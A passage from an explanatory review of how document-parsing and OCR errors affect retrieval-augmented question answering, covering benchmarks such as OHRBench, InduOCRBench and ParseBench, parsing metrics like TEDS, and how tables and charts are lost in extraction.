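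To compare wrong content with formatting errors, Zhang and colleagues counted the share of questions whose evidence passage was no longer a near-exact match for the gold text. At equal shares, wrong content lowered scores far more than formatting errors did. When wrong content affected more than 60 percent of the questions, most search methods and models lost nearly half their score. Formatting errors barely lowered scores on questions about running text, but on tables, formulas and charts they lowered the score of the worst-affected search method by 12.7 percent and that of the worst-affected model by 9.1 percent.

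Text parsed from a damaged page also carries the parser's own formatting, so some of the loss attributed to wrong content may come from formatting. The formatting results suggest that this share is small, though unusual markup such as the Azure tags can still greatly lower a particular model's score.

### Small damage in the wrong place

OHRBench damages whole pages. *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the location of the damage matters when its size stays the same. The study used 349 pages and 975 questions whose answers are 2 to 15 tokens long and appear word for word on the page. Two parsers, MinerU and PP-StructureV3, processed each page in four states.

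Chen and colleagues compared four versions of a page. The first was clean. In the second, they erased about 0.1 percent of the page's area, roughly as much as a line 0.3 millimetres thick across a sheet of A4. In the third, they placed a mark of the same size where it interfered with structure the parser relies on, such as a line of text or the edge of a block. In the fourth, they erased 16.6 percent of the page. The same DeepSeek model answered from the parsed text of each version, and a reply counted only if it matched the answer key exactly.

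| Condition of the page | MinerU: exact answers | MinerU: answer absent from text | PP-StructureV3: exact answers | PP-StructureV3: answer absent from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.5% | 0% | 63.6% | 0% |
| Small erasure | 63.1% | 1.1% | 63.1% | 2.3% |
| Small mark on structure | 56.2% | 13.7% | 58.1% | 12.2% |
| Large erasure | 38.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% | 39.6% |

The small erasure lowered the score by 0.4 points with MinerU and 0.5 with PP-StructureV3. The structural mark lowered it by 7.3 and 5.5 points. The large erasure covered about 150 times as much of the page as the structural mark but lowered the score only three to five times as much.

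Lost text accounts for most of this drop. A thin mark can make a parser skip a whole line and join the text on either side as if nothing were missing. With MinerU, the answer was missing from the parsed text for 13.7 percent of the questions. If the model would have got 63.5 percent of those right, as it did on clean pages, losing them would lower the score by 8.7 points, slightly more than the actual drop. Lost text also made search worse. On the structurally damaged pages, BM25 placed the answer among its top five chunks for 81.0 percent of the questions with MinerU, compared with 93.8 percent after the small erasure.

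Two other answering models, GLM-4-Plus and GLM-5.2 (a 2026 model), gave results similar to DeepSeek's. With MinerU's text, scores under the two small kinds of damage differed by 6.9 points for DeepSeek, 6.1 for GLM-4-Plus and 7.5 for GLM-5.2. With PP-StructureV3, the differences were 5.0, 4.6 and 6.5, in the same order. GLM-5.2 had the largest difference with both parsers, so there is no sign that a newer model makes up for lost lines.

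The harm was also concentrated on a few pages. Chen and colleagues simulated repairing 35 of the 349 pages by swapping in the clean text. Repairing the pages where the most blocks had lost their position or their words recovered 35 percent of the lost score for MinerU and 65 percent for PP-StructureV3. Choosing pages by damaged area recovered about 4 percent, less than choosing at random. Ranking pages by lost blocks requires a clean version of each page, so it helps developers test a parser but can't be used to sort incoming scans.

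These drops are not strictly parsing gaps, because Chen and colleagues had no gold text. They used each parser's output from the clean page as the reference, so mistakes that a parser makes on clean pages don't count. The questions also require no reasoning. In a follow-up on 80 pages with PaddleOCR-VL, a parser built on a vision-language model, the targeted mark caused more structural loss, but the effect on answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

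### What a model can and can't repair

In OHRBench, about half of Qwen2-7B's correct answers came from questions whose evidence contained parsing errors. This is possible because spelling and grammar usually leave only one candidate for a damaged word in ordinary prose. In one example, GOT transcribed a handwritten line as "A is much becver then B", and the model still correctly identified A as the preferred option.

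A misread number, like the shipping company's 413, has no such protection. Dropping "not" from "the tenant may not sublet the flat" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. Names are somewhere in between. In another OHRBench example, about vaccinated infants in a hospital, Qwen2.5-VL misread the disease erysipelas as "crysipelas". The search still found the passage, but the model answered with a list of complaints from elsewhere on the page and missed the 57 deaths.

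A model may still answer correctly after misreading a number if the document repeats the number or gives a total. In a passage about raisin quotas, Qwen2.5-VL turned 210,933 tons into 219,933. The question asked for the total after adding 500 tons, and the page prints that total, 211,493, so the model answered correctly. It would have failed a question about the original figure. The printed total doesn't match that figure, because 210,933 plus 500 is 211,433. A total of 211,493 requires 210,993, so either the original document or the hand-corrected gold text has a wrong digit. A model that checked the arithmetic could detect the mismatch, but most figures in a report can't be checked this way.

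*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a parsing benchmark from LlamaIndex, ranks errors similarly. It treats a changed number or a reversed negation as critical, a typo as minor and extra markup as harmless. The ranking is based on expert judgement rather than on measurements of how each error affects answers, but the OHRBench results on formatting are consistent with it.

Larger models recover better from parsing errors, mainly formatting errors. With severe formatting errors, the share of all questions answered correctly despite damaged evidence was 9.4 points higher for Qwen2-72B than for Qwen2-7B. With wrong content, the difference was 3.5 points. One would expect this if text with formatting errors still contains the answer and misread text often doesn't.

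*MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of real OCR errors in old printed documents. It tested six open models on the same questions, once with corrected text and once with the raw OCR output. On French documents, where about 5 percent of the characters were wrong, the share of replies containing the right answer fell by 19 to 22 percent for every model. Substituted characters did more harm than inserted ones. The German results are unreliable, since native speakers rated the answer key 1.6 out of 5 for correctness.

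The measured losses on the English documents are smaller, between 8 and 15 percent, but they may be understated. GPT-3.5 produced most of the "corrected" English text, and errors left in that text would be expected to shrink the measured gap. On the 513 questions with a hand-checked transcription, Gemma-2 27B lost 20 percent, though the documents differ too, so this isn't proof.

The evidence is mixed on whether having a model correct the text first helps. Piryani and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2 on those 513 questions. Exact matches rose from 9.4 to 12.3 percent, compared with 16.8 percent from the true text, but the share of replies containing the answer fell from 46.2 to 43.1 percent. They conclude that correction helps, though only two of their three measures support this.

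Two 2026 papers on historical documents reach different results on how well newer models correct OCR errors. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports that the best combination of OCR and model correction left only 1.5 percent of characters wrong in 94 hand-transcribed snippets, although smaller models tended to add text of their own. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), model correction made every pipeline's output worse. Some of the counted errors were only modernised spellings, which wouldn't hurt most answers, but the models also introduced mistakes into correct text and couldn't rebuild badly damaged paragraphs. Neither result shows whether a model restores a misread digit.

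### Do the findings hold for current systems?

The answering models in OHRBench are small and date from 2024, and its parsers have successors, so the 14 percent should not be applied to a system from late 2026. A current model would do much better on the gold text and would probably cope with formatting that confused Llama-3.1-8B, but it would have no comparable advantage when the parser has dropped the answer.

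Newer parsers still make many errors. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 parsing models on clean, digitally degraded and real degraded pages. The best average score was 79.7 out of 100, and scores fell by an average of 11.6 points on pages with real-world damage. These scores measure transcription, and a transcription error doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

In tests of recent systems, the quality of the parsed text still affects the answers. OfficeQA Pro found this when it ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the output of three parsers. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026), accuracy on very long documents ranged from 9 to 74 percent depending on the parser, with every later step held fixed. Hui and colleagues ran a similar comparison on tables alone for UDA. None of these studies repeats OHRBench's full design with a current frontier model,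 so it is uncertain how much parsing errors now lower scores on ordinary documents.

The source of the text can also change which model scores best. *From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) tested five small open models on extracting labelled values, such as the total on a receipt, from forms and receipts. The prompts stayed fixed, and the text came either from the datasets' annotations or from one of three OCR engines. In 10 of 27 comparisons, the model that ranked first on the annotated text no longer ranked first on OCR text. The models have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and OCR text may affect larger ones less, but anyone choosing a small model for scanned forms should test it on them.

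*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) seems to conflict with the other experiments. It had models transcribe images of text and then answer from their transcriptions. Across models and datasets, the correlation between the share of wrong characters and the accuracy of the answers was only about 0.17, and several models answered well despite a moderate number of errors. This weakens the idea that the error rate alone drives the score, but the results are compatible, because a character error rate gives a wrong letter in "consequence" the same weight as a wrong digit in 418, though the digit may matter more to the answer. The paper's small check on handwriting couldn't rule out harm from errors in the few characters that an answer depends on.

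## Does a good parsing score predict good answers?

Few developers run thousands of questions through a full pipeline before choosing a parser. Most look at a parsing score, which measures how closely a parser's output matches gold text. Large differences in this score predict differences in answer quality, because a parser that loses half a page scores badly and leaves the model without the evidence. Among parsers scoring above 90, the score is a much weaker guide, since the usual formulas measure how much of the output is wrong, while an answer may depend on one digit or one crossed-out word.

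### How parsers are scored

The score for running text usually starts from the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the gold text gives the character error rate:

character error rate = edits ÷ characters in the gold text

If a parser reads 418 as 413 on a page of 2,000 characters and makes no other mistake, its error rate is 0.05 percent.

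The standard score for tables is TEDS (tree-edit-distance-based similarity), introduced in *Image-based table recognition* (Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes, 2019). It treats a table as a tree that branches into a head and a body, then into rows, then into cells. Adding or removing a node adds 1 to the edit distance between two trees. Changing a cell's text adds between 0 and 1, depending on the edit distance between the two texts.

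TEDS = 1 − (total cost of the changes ÷ number of nodes in the larger tree)

Suppose the shipping company's table has three columns, for the region, 2025 and 2024. The 2025 figures are 418, 356 and 227, and the 2024 figures are 402, 349 and 245. With its heading row, the table has 12 cells and 4 rows. The head, the body and the table itself bring the total to 19 nodes. Reading 418 as 413 changes one character out of three, so the penalty is one third, and TEDS is 1 − 0.333 ÷ 19, or 98.2 percent.

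| What the parser does | TEDS | 2025 total according to its table |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the table correctly | 100% | 1,001 |
| Reads 418 as 413 | 98.2% | 996 |
| Swaps the headings 2025 and 2024 but leaves the figures in place | 97.4% | 996 |
| Puts the 2024 column first, heading and figures together | 76.3% | 1,001 |

The last change is harmless but lowers the score by far the most. The wrong digit would lower the score even less in a larger table. With 30 rows and six columns, TEDS would be 99.8 percent.

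Zhong and colleagues wanted this leniency because the older measure gave no credit for a cell with a single wrong character. In their example, a table with about a tenth of its characters altered scored 93.2 percent on TEDS and 19.1 percent on the older measure. Partial credit helps show whether a table reader is improving, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular figure is right.

Reading-order scores apply the same idea to whole blocks of text. *Read, Parse, Describe* (2026) numbers the blocks on a page and computes the edit distance between the parser's sequence and the correct one. If the correct order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the parser outputs 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, correcting it takes two replacements, so the score is 1 − 2 ÷ 5, or 60 percent.

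*OmniDocBench*, by Ouyang, Qu and colleagues, is the best-known benchmark that combines these scores. It contains 981 pages of nine types, from academic papers to newspapers and handwritten notes. Its scores exclude headers, footers, page numbers, page footnotes and captions because parsers treat them so differently. A parser can therefore drop every page footnote without lowering its score, but a question about one would then fail.

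Scores on OmniDocBench are now very high. LlamaIndex's *OmniDocBench is Saturated, What's Next for OCR Benchmarks?* cites 94.6 percent for GLM-OCR but argues that parsing is still far from solved. LlamaIndex sells a parser and publishes a rival benchmark, but independent evidence also shows that high text scores can hide serious errors. *FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 9,481 facts on 859 financial pages survived conversion. PP-OCRv5 had a lower (better) edit distance than MinerU2.5, 3.1 against 6.0 percent, yet it preserved fewer of the facts, 91.9 against 94.6 percent. MinerU2.5 kept only 54 percent of the monetary units, such as a dollar sign or the word "million", and an amount without its unit can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

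People's judgements of OCR output support the same conclusion. In *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, Nguyen and Zang (2026) had a language model rate each error from 0 (cosmetic) to 1 (beyond repair), then weighted the errors by these ratings instead of counting them equally. Misreading "strategically" as "strategicallv" adds little to the weighted error rate, while misreading the agency name AGFD as ACFD adds a lot. Across whole transcriptions, a plain error rate that ignores case and punctuation matched readers' ratings slightly better than the weighted rate did. Nguyen and Zang also tested pairs of transcriptions that the weighted rate and the unadjusted error rate ranked in opposite order. English readers agreed with the weighted rate on 71 percent of these pairs and with the plain rate that ignores case and punctuation on 58 percent. Chinese readers showed a similar preference, but Vietnamese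 readers showed none.

### Parsing scores and answers on the same documents

*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* goes beyond readers' ratings and compares parsing scores with answers to questions. Its benchmark, InduOCRBench, draws on 10,000 documents from company workflows in 12 industries. Most were simple, but 11 difficult types caused a disproportionate share of the failures. These types include very wide or very tall pages, watermarks, old books, tables that run over several pages, and text whose colour or strikethrough carries meaning. The benchmark contains 570 documents, with 3,402 pages, covering these types and some normal documents. Annotators corrected a machine transcription of each document and recorded its bold type, underlining and colours.

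Ten parsers processed the documents, and every later step was the same for all of them. The pipeline cut the parsed text into chunks of at most 256 tokens, searched them by meaning and gave the ten best matches to GPT-5. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, graded GPT-5's answers.

Every parser scored lower on InduOCRBench than on OmniDocBench. PaddleOCR-VL's average score for text, formulas and tables fell from 92.9 to 78.2, with drops of 8 points for text and 19 for tables. Despite this drop, it came first on InduOCRBench, but the order below it changed a lot. HunyuanOCR fell from first on OmniDocBench, with 94.1, to fifth, with 68.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from fifth to second. Rankings also shifted in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, where Gemini 3.6 Flash was sixth on clean pages and first on pages with real-world damage. A ranking on clean pages is thus a poor basis for choosing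 a parser for difficult ones. The researchers chose InduOCRBench's documents for their difficulty, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how parsers perform on ordinary documents.

The paper gives both scores for nine of the difficult types. The parsing scores are averages over the ten parsers.

| Document type | Parsing score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual fonts | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| Meaningful colour, underlining or crossing-out | 82.9 | 52.8 |
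| Watermarks | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Very high resolution | 78.8 | 85.2 |
| Complex backgrounds | 77.4 | 88.7 |
| Historical books | 42.8 | 50.2 |
| Tables across pages | 40.7 | 63.8 |
| Very wide pages | 28.1 | 49.1 |
| Very tall pages | 23.6 | 42.6 |

The parsing score predicted quite well which document types would cause trouble, with one large exception. Coloured and crossed-out text had nearly twice the parsing score of historical books but about the same answer score. The rank correlation between the two scores, which is 1 when they put the document types in the same order, is 0.78 with every row included and 0.95 without the second row.

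On watermarked pages, the answers scored about ten points higher than the parsing. The paper attributes this to the language model, which can fill in damaged characters when the rest of the page is intact. That probably explains some of the difference, but each question depends on only a few lines of a document. If the damage is elsewhere, the model can answer correctly without repairing anything, so the difference doesn't measure how much the model repaired.

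The 30-point gap for coloured and crossed-out text also needs careful interpretation. The researchers wrote these questions by hand and referred to the styling, for example to underlined passages or notes in red, whereas GPT-5 wrote the questions for the other types. A parser that drops the styling will almost inevitably fail such questions. The gap would probably be smaller for everyday questions about the same documents.

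Still, an everyday question can fail for the same reason, as the paper's main example shows. A contract originally set a delivery deadline of ninety days and a penalty of $5,000 for each day of delay. Someone crossed out both figures and wrote in sixty days and $2,000, so the terms are clear on the page. The parser copied every character correctly but dropped the lines through the old figures, so the text read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". When asked about the terms, the system couldn't tell which ones applied and attributed the conflict to "drafting errors" in the contract. The character error rate would be zero, yet a lawyer relying on the answer might reopen negotiations over a sound clause.

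To find where such losses arise, the researchers compared how often the search returned the evidence and how often the final answer was correct with PaddleOCR-VL's text and with gold text.

| Document type | Fall in evidence found (points) | Fall in correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very tall pages | 21.8 | 20.2 |
| Very wide pages | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Several columns | 19.6 | 32.0 |
| Tables across pages | 11.1 | 22.0 |
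| Meaningful colour, underlining or crossing-out | 10.6 | 41.2 |

On very tall and very wide pages, the search failed to find the evidence, and the answers fell by about the same amount. With crossed-out text, the search usually worked because all the words were still there, and roughly three quarters of the loss came after the search, so a better search engine would do little for the contract. This division between search losses and later losses covers only one parser, though the overall pattern held when the researchers changed the search method and the way they cut up the text. Cutting up the text differently moved the average loss only from 16.7 to 16.2 points.

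A simpler parsing measure is whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the parsed text. *DISCO* (2026) applied it to questions about multi-page documents. Text from Microsoft's Azure parser contained 50.5 percent of the answers and text from Mistral OCR 3 contained 39.1 percent, and *DISCO* reports a similar difference in final accuracy. But with one prompt, the replies based on Mistral's text contained the right answer most often, 57.9 percent of the time. This is weak evidence against the parsing measure, because a long reply has more chances to include the right phrase. The same replies scored zero on a stricter measure meant for short answers.

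### Scores that weigh the errors

*Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper, 2026) tested existing table scores against human judgement. Three people rated 518 pairs of original and parsed tables from 0 to 10, according to whether the values, the headings and the links between them had survived. TEDS correlated with their ratings at 0.68. GriTS, which compares tables as grids and so avoids some of TEDS's sensitivity to markup, reached 0.70. A language model that listed the errors and then gave a grade did much better, with a correlation of 0.93 for Gemma-4-31b, an open model from Google.

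Horn and Keuper's examples show why the older scores do worse. Losing a decimal point turns 1.12 into 112 and losing a minus sign turns −2.8 into 2.8, yet each error changes only one character. Writing "N/A" for a dash changes more characters but keeps the meaning. Of the 21 parsers they tested, three had the same TEDS of 0.78, but the model graded them 6.5, 8.0 and 8.4 out of 10.

The human raters saw possible errors that Claude Opus 4.6 had marked beforehand, which may have pulled their ratings closer to a language model's ratings. Gemma wasn't used for the marking and scored nearly as high as Claude, so the effect is probably small. All the tables come from scientific papers, and the study doesn't test whether a better grade means better answers.

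*ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) changed how tables are scored. LlamaIndex published the benchmark in April 2026, with about 2,000 pages from insurance, finance and government documents. Its table measure treats each row as a record and counts how many values sit under the correct heading. On the shipping company's table, the wrong digit would score 88.9 percent, the swapped year headings 33.3 percent, and the reordered columns 100 percent. These scores match the damage to the answer much more closely than TEDS scores do. The published table score is less strict, because it averages this measure with GriTS.

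ParseBench also tests formatting that changes meaning. In one example, similar to the contract, a price of $49.99 is crossed out and replaced by $39.99. If the parser drops the strikethrough, both prices look valid. Parsers vary widely on these tests. Amazon's Textract scored 74.8 percent on the text of the pages and 3.7 percent on their formatting. It would be a bad choice for edited contracts, but you couldn't tell that from its text score.

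In November 2026, Doulcet and colleagues at LlamaIndex published ParseBench-2, which criticises the original ParseBench. They made artificial changes to correct outputs, some of them critical errors and some harmless, and checked how the original scores responded. The formatting score reacted strongly enough to only 5 percent of the critical errors, and the table score penalised 80 percent of the harmless changes.

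For the new scores, Doulcet and colleagues first set how many points out of 100 each kind of error should remove from an otherwise correct page. A critical error must remove at least 10 points, however long the page is. A major error must remove at least 5, a minor one between 1 and 25, and a harmless change none. Coding agents then revised the scoring rules until no further revision brought the scores closer to these targets. At one stage, changing 35 to 3.5 in a table lowered the score by the required 10 points in only 56 percent of the test tables, but a revision raised that share to 98 percent. The finished scores meet most but not all of the targets. The formatting score drops by enough for 96 percent of the critical errors, and in the weakest of the six parts, 3.4 percent of the harmless changes still lower the score.

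ParseBench-2's final score is the lower of two numbers. One measures how much of the page the parser recovered, and the other starts at 100 and subtracts a penalty for each serious error, so accurate parsing of the rest of the page can't make up for an invented or altered figure. On one page, Mistral OCR 4.1 added a table of percentages that did not exist. ParseBench gave this output 98.6, the same score as a correct one, while ParseBench-2 gives it 58.7.

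ParseBench-2's scores follow its rules far more closely than older scores do, but LlamaIndex wrote those rules and measured the agreement on the same test cases it had used to develop the scores. Doulcet and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the scores predict errors in real applications. InduOCRBench compares parsing scores with answers, but no one has yet done this for a severity-weighted score.

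Doulcet and colleagues also disagree with Horn and Keuper about using a language model as the grader. When Doulcet's team showed Claude Haiku 5.5 two flawed outputs, it preferred the one with the more serious error in 29 percent of comparisons. Both results can be right, because grading one table against its original is easier than weighing a wrong number against a missing paragraph. The prompts also differed. Doulcet's team used one from Reducto, a competitor of LlamaIndex, without tuning it.

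### Who makes the tests

Companies and laboratories that build parsers also make several of the benchmarks, and their own products tend to do well.

| Benchmark | Maker | Maker's own parser in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench | Shanghai AI Laboratory | MinerU, first on English pages and second on Chinese |
| InduOCRBench | researchers at Qihoo 360, a Chinese internet company | none |
| FinCriticalED | several universities and The Fin AI | none |
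| Horn and Keuper's table test | Offenburg and Mannheim universities | none |
| ParseBench | LlamaIndex | LlamaParse, first and second of 14 |
| ParseBench-2 | LlamaIndex | LlamaParse, first, second and fourth of 44 |

OHRBench also shares several authors with MinerU, although Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL came first on that benchmark. None of this proves that a ranking is wrong, and LlamaIndex and the Shanghai laboratory have published their data and code, so others can rerun the tests. But a benchmark's maker chooses the pages, settings and weights, and can tune its own product to the same priorities.

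The ranking in ParseBench-2 depends on how its parts are weighted. The overall score averages six equally weighted parts, and LlamaParse's best version leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 90.1 to 85.7. Most of that lead comes from charts, where LlamaParse scores 92.6 and Claude 74.1. On text and tables alone, Claude is slightly ahead, averaging 93.4 against 92.5. A team that mostly asks about contracts could therefore reasonably choose differently from one that needs to extract figures from charts.

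## What goes wrong with tables and figures?

A number in a table means little without its row, column and unit. A parser can copy every character correctly and still lose track of which row, column and unit a number belongs to. Charts are harder still because many don't label their values, so the reader has to estimate them by comparing the height of a bar or line with the axis.

### How a table comes apart

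Suppose the shipping company's report contains the table below. On the page, the headings "Revenue" and "Ships" each span two columns, and a line above the table gives the unit of revenue as millions of dollars. The company has no 2025 figure for its European ships. The raised 1 points to a footnote about a ferry business that the company has since sold.

| Region | Revenue | | Ships | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
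| | 2025 | 2024 | 2025 | 2024 |
| Asia | 418 | 402 | 31 | 29 |
| Europe | 356 | 349 | | 24 |
| Americas | 227 | 245¹ | 18 | 17 |

A program that extracts plain text row by row, with no way to mark an empty cell, produces this:

```
Region Revenue Ships
2025 2024 2025 2024
Asia 418 402 31 29
Europe 356 349 24
Americas 227 2451 18 17
```

All the characters have survived, but Europe's row now has three numbers where the other rows have four. The 24 has moved into the 2025 column, so a model may well answer that Europe had 24 ships in 2025, when the page gives no number for that year. In the last row, the footnote mark has merged with the revenue figure, and the 2024 total comes out as 3,202 instead of 996. ParseBench (Zhang et al.) describes the same fault in running text, where "See note¹" becomes "See note1" and the link to the footnote is lost.

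The extracted text no longer shows how many columns each merged heading covers. A reader who sees two headings above four years will guess that each covers two, which happens to be right here. But the top line of the text would be the same if the table had three columns of revenue and one of ships.

Nested headings cause a similar problem. *OfficeQA Pro* reproduces a Treasury table from September 1990 that has one "Total" column under "Currency" and another under "Coin". For the amounts outstanding, the first is about $297.5 billion and the second about $19.6 billion. If a parser keeps only the lowest layer of headings, the model gets two columns called "Total" with no heading to distinguish them.

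A table's units and footnotes usually sit outside its grid of cells, so a parser can get every cell right and still lose them. *OfficeQA Pro* found that even the best of the three parsers Databricks tried lost subheadings, descriptions and footnotes, and shifted or dropped rows and columns.

Retrieval can separate a table from its headings even when the parser has kept them. Databricks tried replacing its agents' plain file search with a search over chunks of text. The agents struggled with chunks such as the middle of a table without its header, and scores fell by an average of 27 percent. Adding the document's name and date, the page header and any table titles to each chunk reduced the drop to 12 percent.

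Parsing errors are more likely to affect questions that combine many cells. One sample question in *OfficeQA Pro* needs the 24 monthly figures for national defence spending in 1940 and 1953. If a parser gets each number right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 24 right only 79 percent of the time. Databricks highlights two wrong entries in one of the benchmark's parsed tables, which covers monthly spending from 1940 to 1943.

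### The same tables supplied in five ways

In 2024, Hui and colleagues measured how much table extraction affects models' answers by giving them the page known to contain the answer and changing only how its table was extracted. One set of questions, from company earnings reports, had numeric or yes/no answers, with a 1 percent tolerance for rounding. The other set, from scientific papers, was scored with F1, which measures word overlap.

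The models received the tables in five forms. The first three were a version checked by hand, Markdown that GPT-4o wrote from an image of the table, and raw text from the pypdf library. The fourth came from a classic vision parser, which uses separate programs to detect the layout, read the characters and rebuild the grid. The fifth was that parser's output after a language model converted it to Markdown.

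| Form of the table | GPT-4-Turbo, finance | Llama-3-8B, finance | GPT-4-Turbo, papers | Llama-3-8B, papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by hand | 71.9 | 59.5 | 42.8 | 35.8 |
| Markdown from GPT-4o | 72.4 | 56.3 | 44.3 | 37.7 |
| Raw text | 68.0 | 51.6 | 42.4 | 36.5 |
| Classic vision parser | 61.3 | 44.6 | 38.6 | 34.6 |
| Classic parser plus language model | 52.4 | 40.2 | 40.7 | 32.1 |

On the financial tables, raw text lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score by 3.9 points and the much smaller Llama-3-8B's by 7.9. The classic parser lowered their scores by 10.6 and 14.9 points. Raw text usually contains every number, and a strong model can work out the columns from the line breaks and the order of the numbers. A weaker model is worse at this, so it gains more from a parser that identifies the columns beforehand.

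With the worst input, the two models' scores fell by nearly the same amount, 19.5 and 19.3 points, probably because figures were missing or in the wrong place. Such errors can lower a strong reader's score as much as a weak reader's, as they did in the OHRBench tests.

Raw text beat the classic parser in all four columns. Hui and colleagues explain that the tables were fairly simple, so line breaks and spaces were often enough, while the classic parser failed on tables with unusual layouts. In their example, raw extraction ran the column headings together but kept the contents, and the classic parser left cells blank. Converting the parser's output to Markdown with a language model couldn't restore the missing values.

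The experiment also favoured raw text in a way the paper doesn't discuss. The raw text came from pypdf, the same library Hui and colleagues used to select UDA's documents, so files that pypdf parses badly were less likely to be in the test.

On the papers, GPT-4o's Markdown scored slightly higher than the hand-checked tables with both models. Hui and colleagues suggest that the Markdown preserved cues that help a model pick out the important parts. The top three inputs are within two points of each other for each model, so the order could also be due to chance.

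These models and parsers are long out of date, but the lesson about weak readers still applies to anyone running a small model on their own machines. Two parsers that give similar results with a frontier model may give very different results with a small one.

### Does the format of the table matter?

After a parser identifies a table's structure, it has to write the table as text. HTML can mark a cell as spanning several columns or rows, but ordinary Markdown, which draws tables with vertical bars, and CSV, which separates cells with commas, cannot. Even so, most comparisons find only small differences between HTML and Markdown when models answer questions about a table's contents.

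In *LTEM*, Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) compared six formats with five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,089 artificial tables and 515 real tables with nested headings. *TableEval* (2025), *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) and *OfficeQA Pro*, which tested 11 models, also compared HTML with Markdown.

| Test | HTML's lead over Markdown, in points |
|---|---|
| *TableEval* | about +2 |
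| Kim and colleagues, artificial tables | +0.2 |
| Kim and colleagues, real tables | +1.0 |
| *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* | −4.7 to +0.7, depending on model and dataset |
| *OfficeQA Pro* | −9.0 to +3.8, depending on model; −0.4 on average |

Databricks concludes that HTML is slightly better than Markdown because it scored higher with 7 of the 11 models. Markdown's average score was slightly higher, though, mainly because Claude Opus 4.5 answered 12 more of the 133 questions correctly with it. Databricks had also preserved most of the table structure in its Markdown by joining each column's nested headings into one, such as "Sept 30, 1990 > Currency > Total", so the model could tell which "Total" it was looking at in either format. The comparison suggests that keeping the headings matters more than the choice of markup.

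HTML's advantage is much larger on questions about a table's structure. Most of the gain in *TableEval* came from tasks such as finding merged cells, on which all three models did about twice as well with HTML. Few people ask which cells are merged, so this advantage matters less in practice.

Complex tables remain hard for models even when the format describes them fully. Kim and colleagues found that models given Markdown tables answered 84.5 percent of questions correctly when the tables had simple headings, 78.7 percent when they had merged cells and 73.5 percent when they had nested headings. With the researchers' own format, which extends Markdown to mark every merged cell, the models scored 84.7, 79.1 and 73.7 percent. The more complex tables also had about twice as many columns, which may account for part of the drop.

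Markdown uses 42 percent fewer tokens than HTML in *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of telecommunications tables, and 8 to 17 percent fewer in *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*. CSV uses even fewer tokens, but on the real tables of Kim and colleagues it scored 26.6 percent against HTML's 29.5. Their main score requires the whole answer to match, including the wording. When they compared only the numbers in the answers, the gap almost disappeared, at 51.5 against 51.9 percent.

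Some models handle a particular format badly. Qwen3-235B did far worse with LaTeX, the typesetting language of scientific papers, than with any other format, which lowered LaTeX's average across the five models. *TeleTables* found that HTML worked best for most models, but Markdown worked slightly better for Llama models. On the same benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 77.2 percent with pictures of the tables and 85.6 percent with HTML.

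The format may matter more when a model has to write a table, as a vision-language parser does. Kim and colleagues asked three models to rebuild real tables from written descriptions. In HTML, 96 percent of the results were at least 70 percent similar to the reference table, compared with 41 percent in Markdown. The models worked from descriptions, not page images, so this is only indirect evidence about parsers.

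### Finding a figure, reading it and calculating

A system that answers a question about a chart has to find the figure, read values from it and often calculate with them. Zou and colleagues describe a DocBench question about a percentage change on which three systems each failed at a different step. KimiChat didn't find the chart, which was on page 17. Claude 3 read the two values as 288 and 348 instead of 326 and 390. GPT-4 read both values correctly but miscalculated the percentage.

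KimiChat needed better search, Claude 3 needed better image reading, and a calculator could have helped GPT-4. In a larger test, giving each system first the oracle page (the page containing the answer) and then the correct values would show which of these fixes it needs.

The final answer can also hide a misreading. If the change is measured from the smaller value to the larger, the correct answer is a 19.6 percent rise. Claude 3's wrong values give 20.8 percent, which a lenient grader might accept. Asking for the two values along with the percentage would expose the error.

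DocBench combines questions about tables and figures into one score, so we can learn little from it about charts alone. On these questions, GPT-4 scored 74.7 percent with file upload and 63.3 percent in the parse-then-read pipeline, which received no images. Zou and colleagues suggest that the pipeline did so well because the parser extracted some tables as text and because documents often describe their figures in words.

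### What remains when a parser drops a chart

Suppose the shipping report has a bar chart of fleet size from 2021 to 2025, with no numbers on the bars. A parse-then-read model can receive the chart in several forms.

| What the parser writes | What the model can still answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or a placeholder | Only what the surrounding text repeats |
| The caption, "Fleet size, 2021–2025" | Whether the report covers fleet size |
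| The characters in the picture, such as "0 20 40 60 80 2021 2022" | Which years the chart covers |
| A description, such as "The fleet grew every year" | Whether the fleet grew, but not by how much |
| A table of estimated values | The fleet in any year, within the error of the estimate |

Replacing a chart with a description can be more misleading than leaving the chart out, because the description reads like complete content and gives no sign that the chart also held five values. If asked for the fleet size in 2023, the model should reply that the text gives no figure, but it may take a number from elsewhere in the report. A missing chart also affects search, because a query about fleet size can't match a chart that has no text in the parsed file.

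Databricks' parsed Treasury files left out the figures, and *OfficeQA Pro* reports that agents struggled on questions that needed them. Parsing still improved results in that study, even though the parsed text couldn't support answers to some questions. Giving agents the images didn't solve the problem, because they couldn't read dense financial charts precisely enough.

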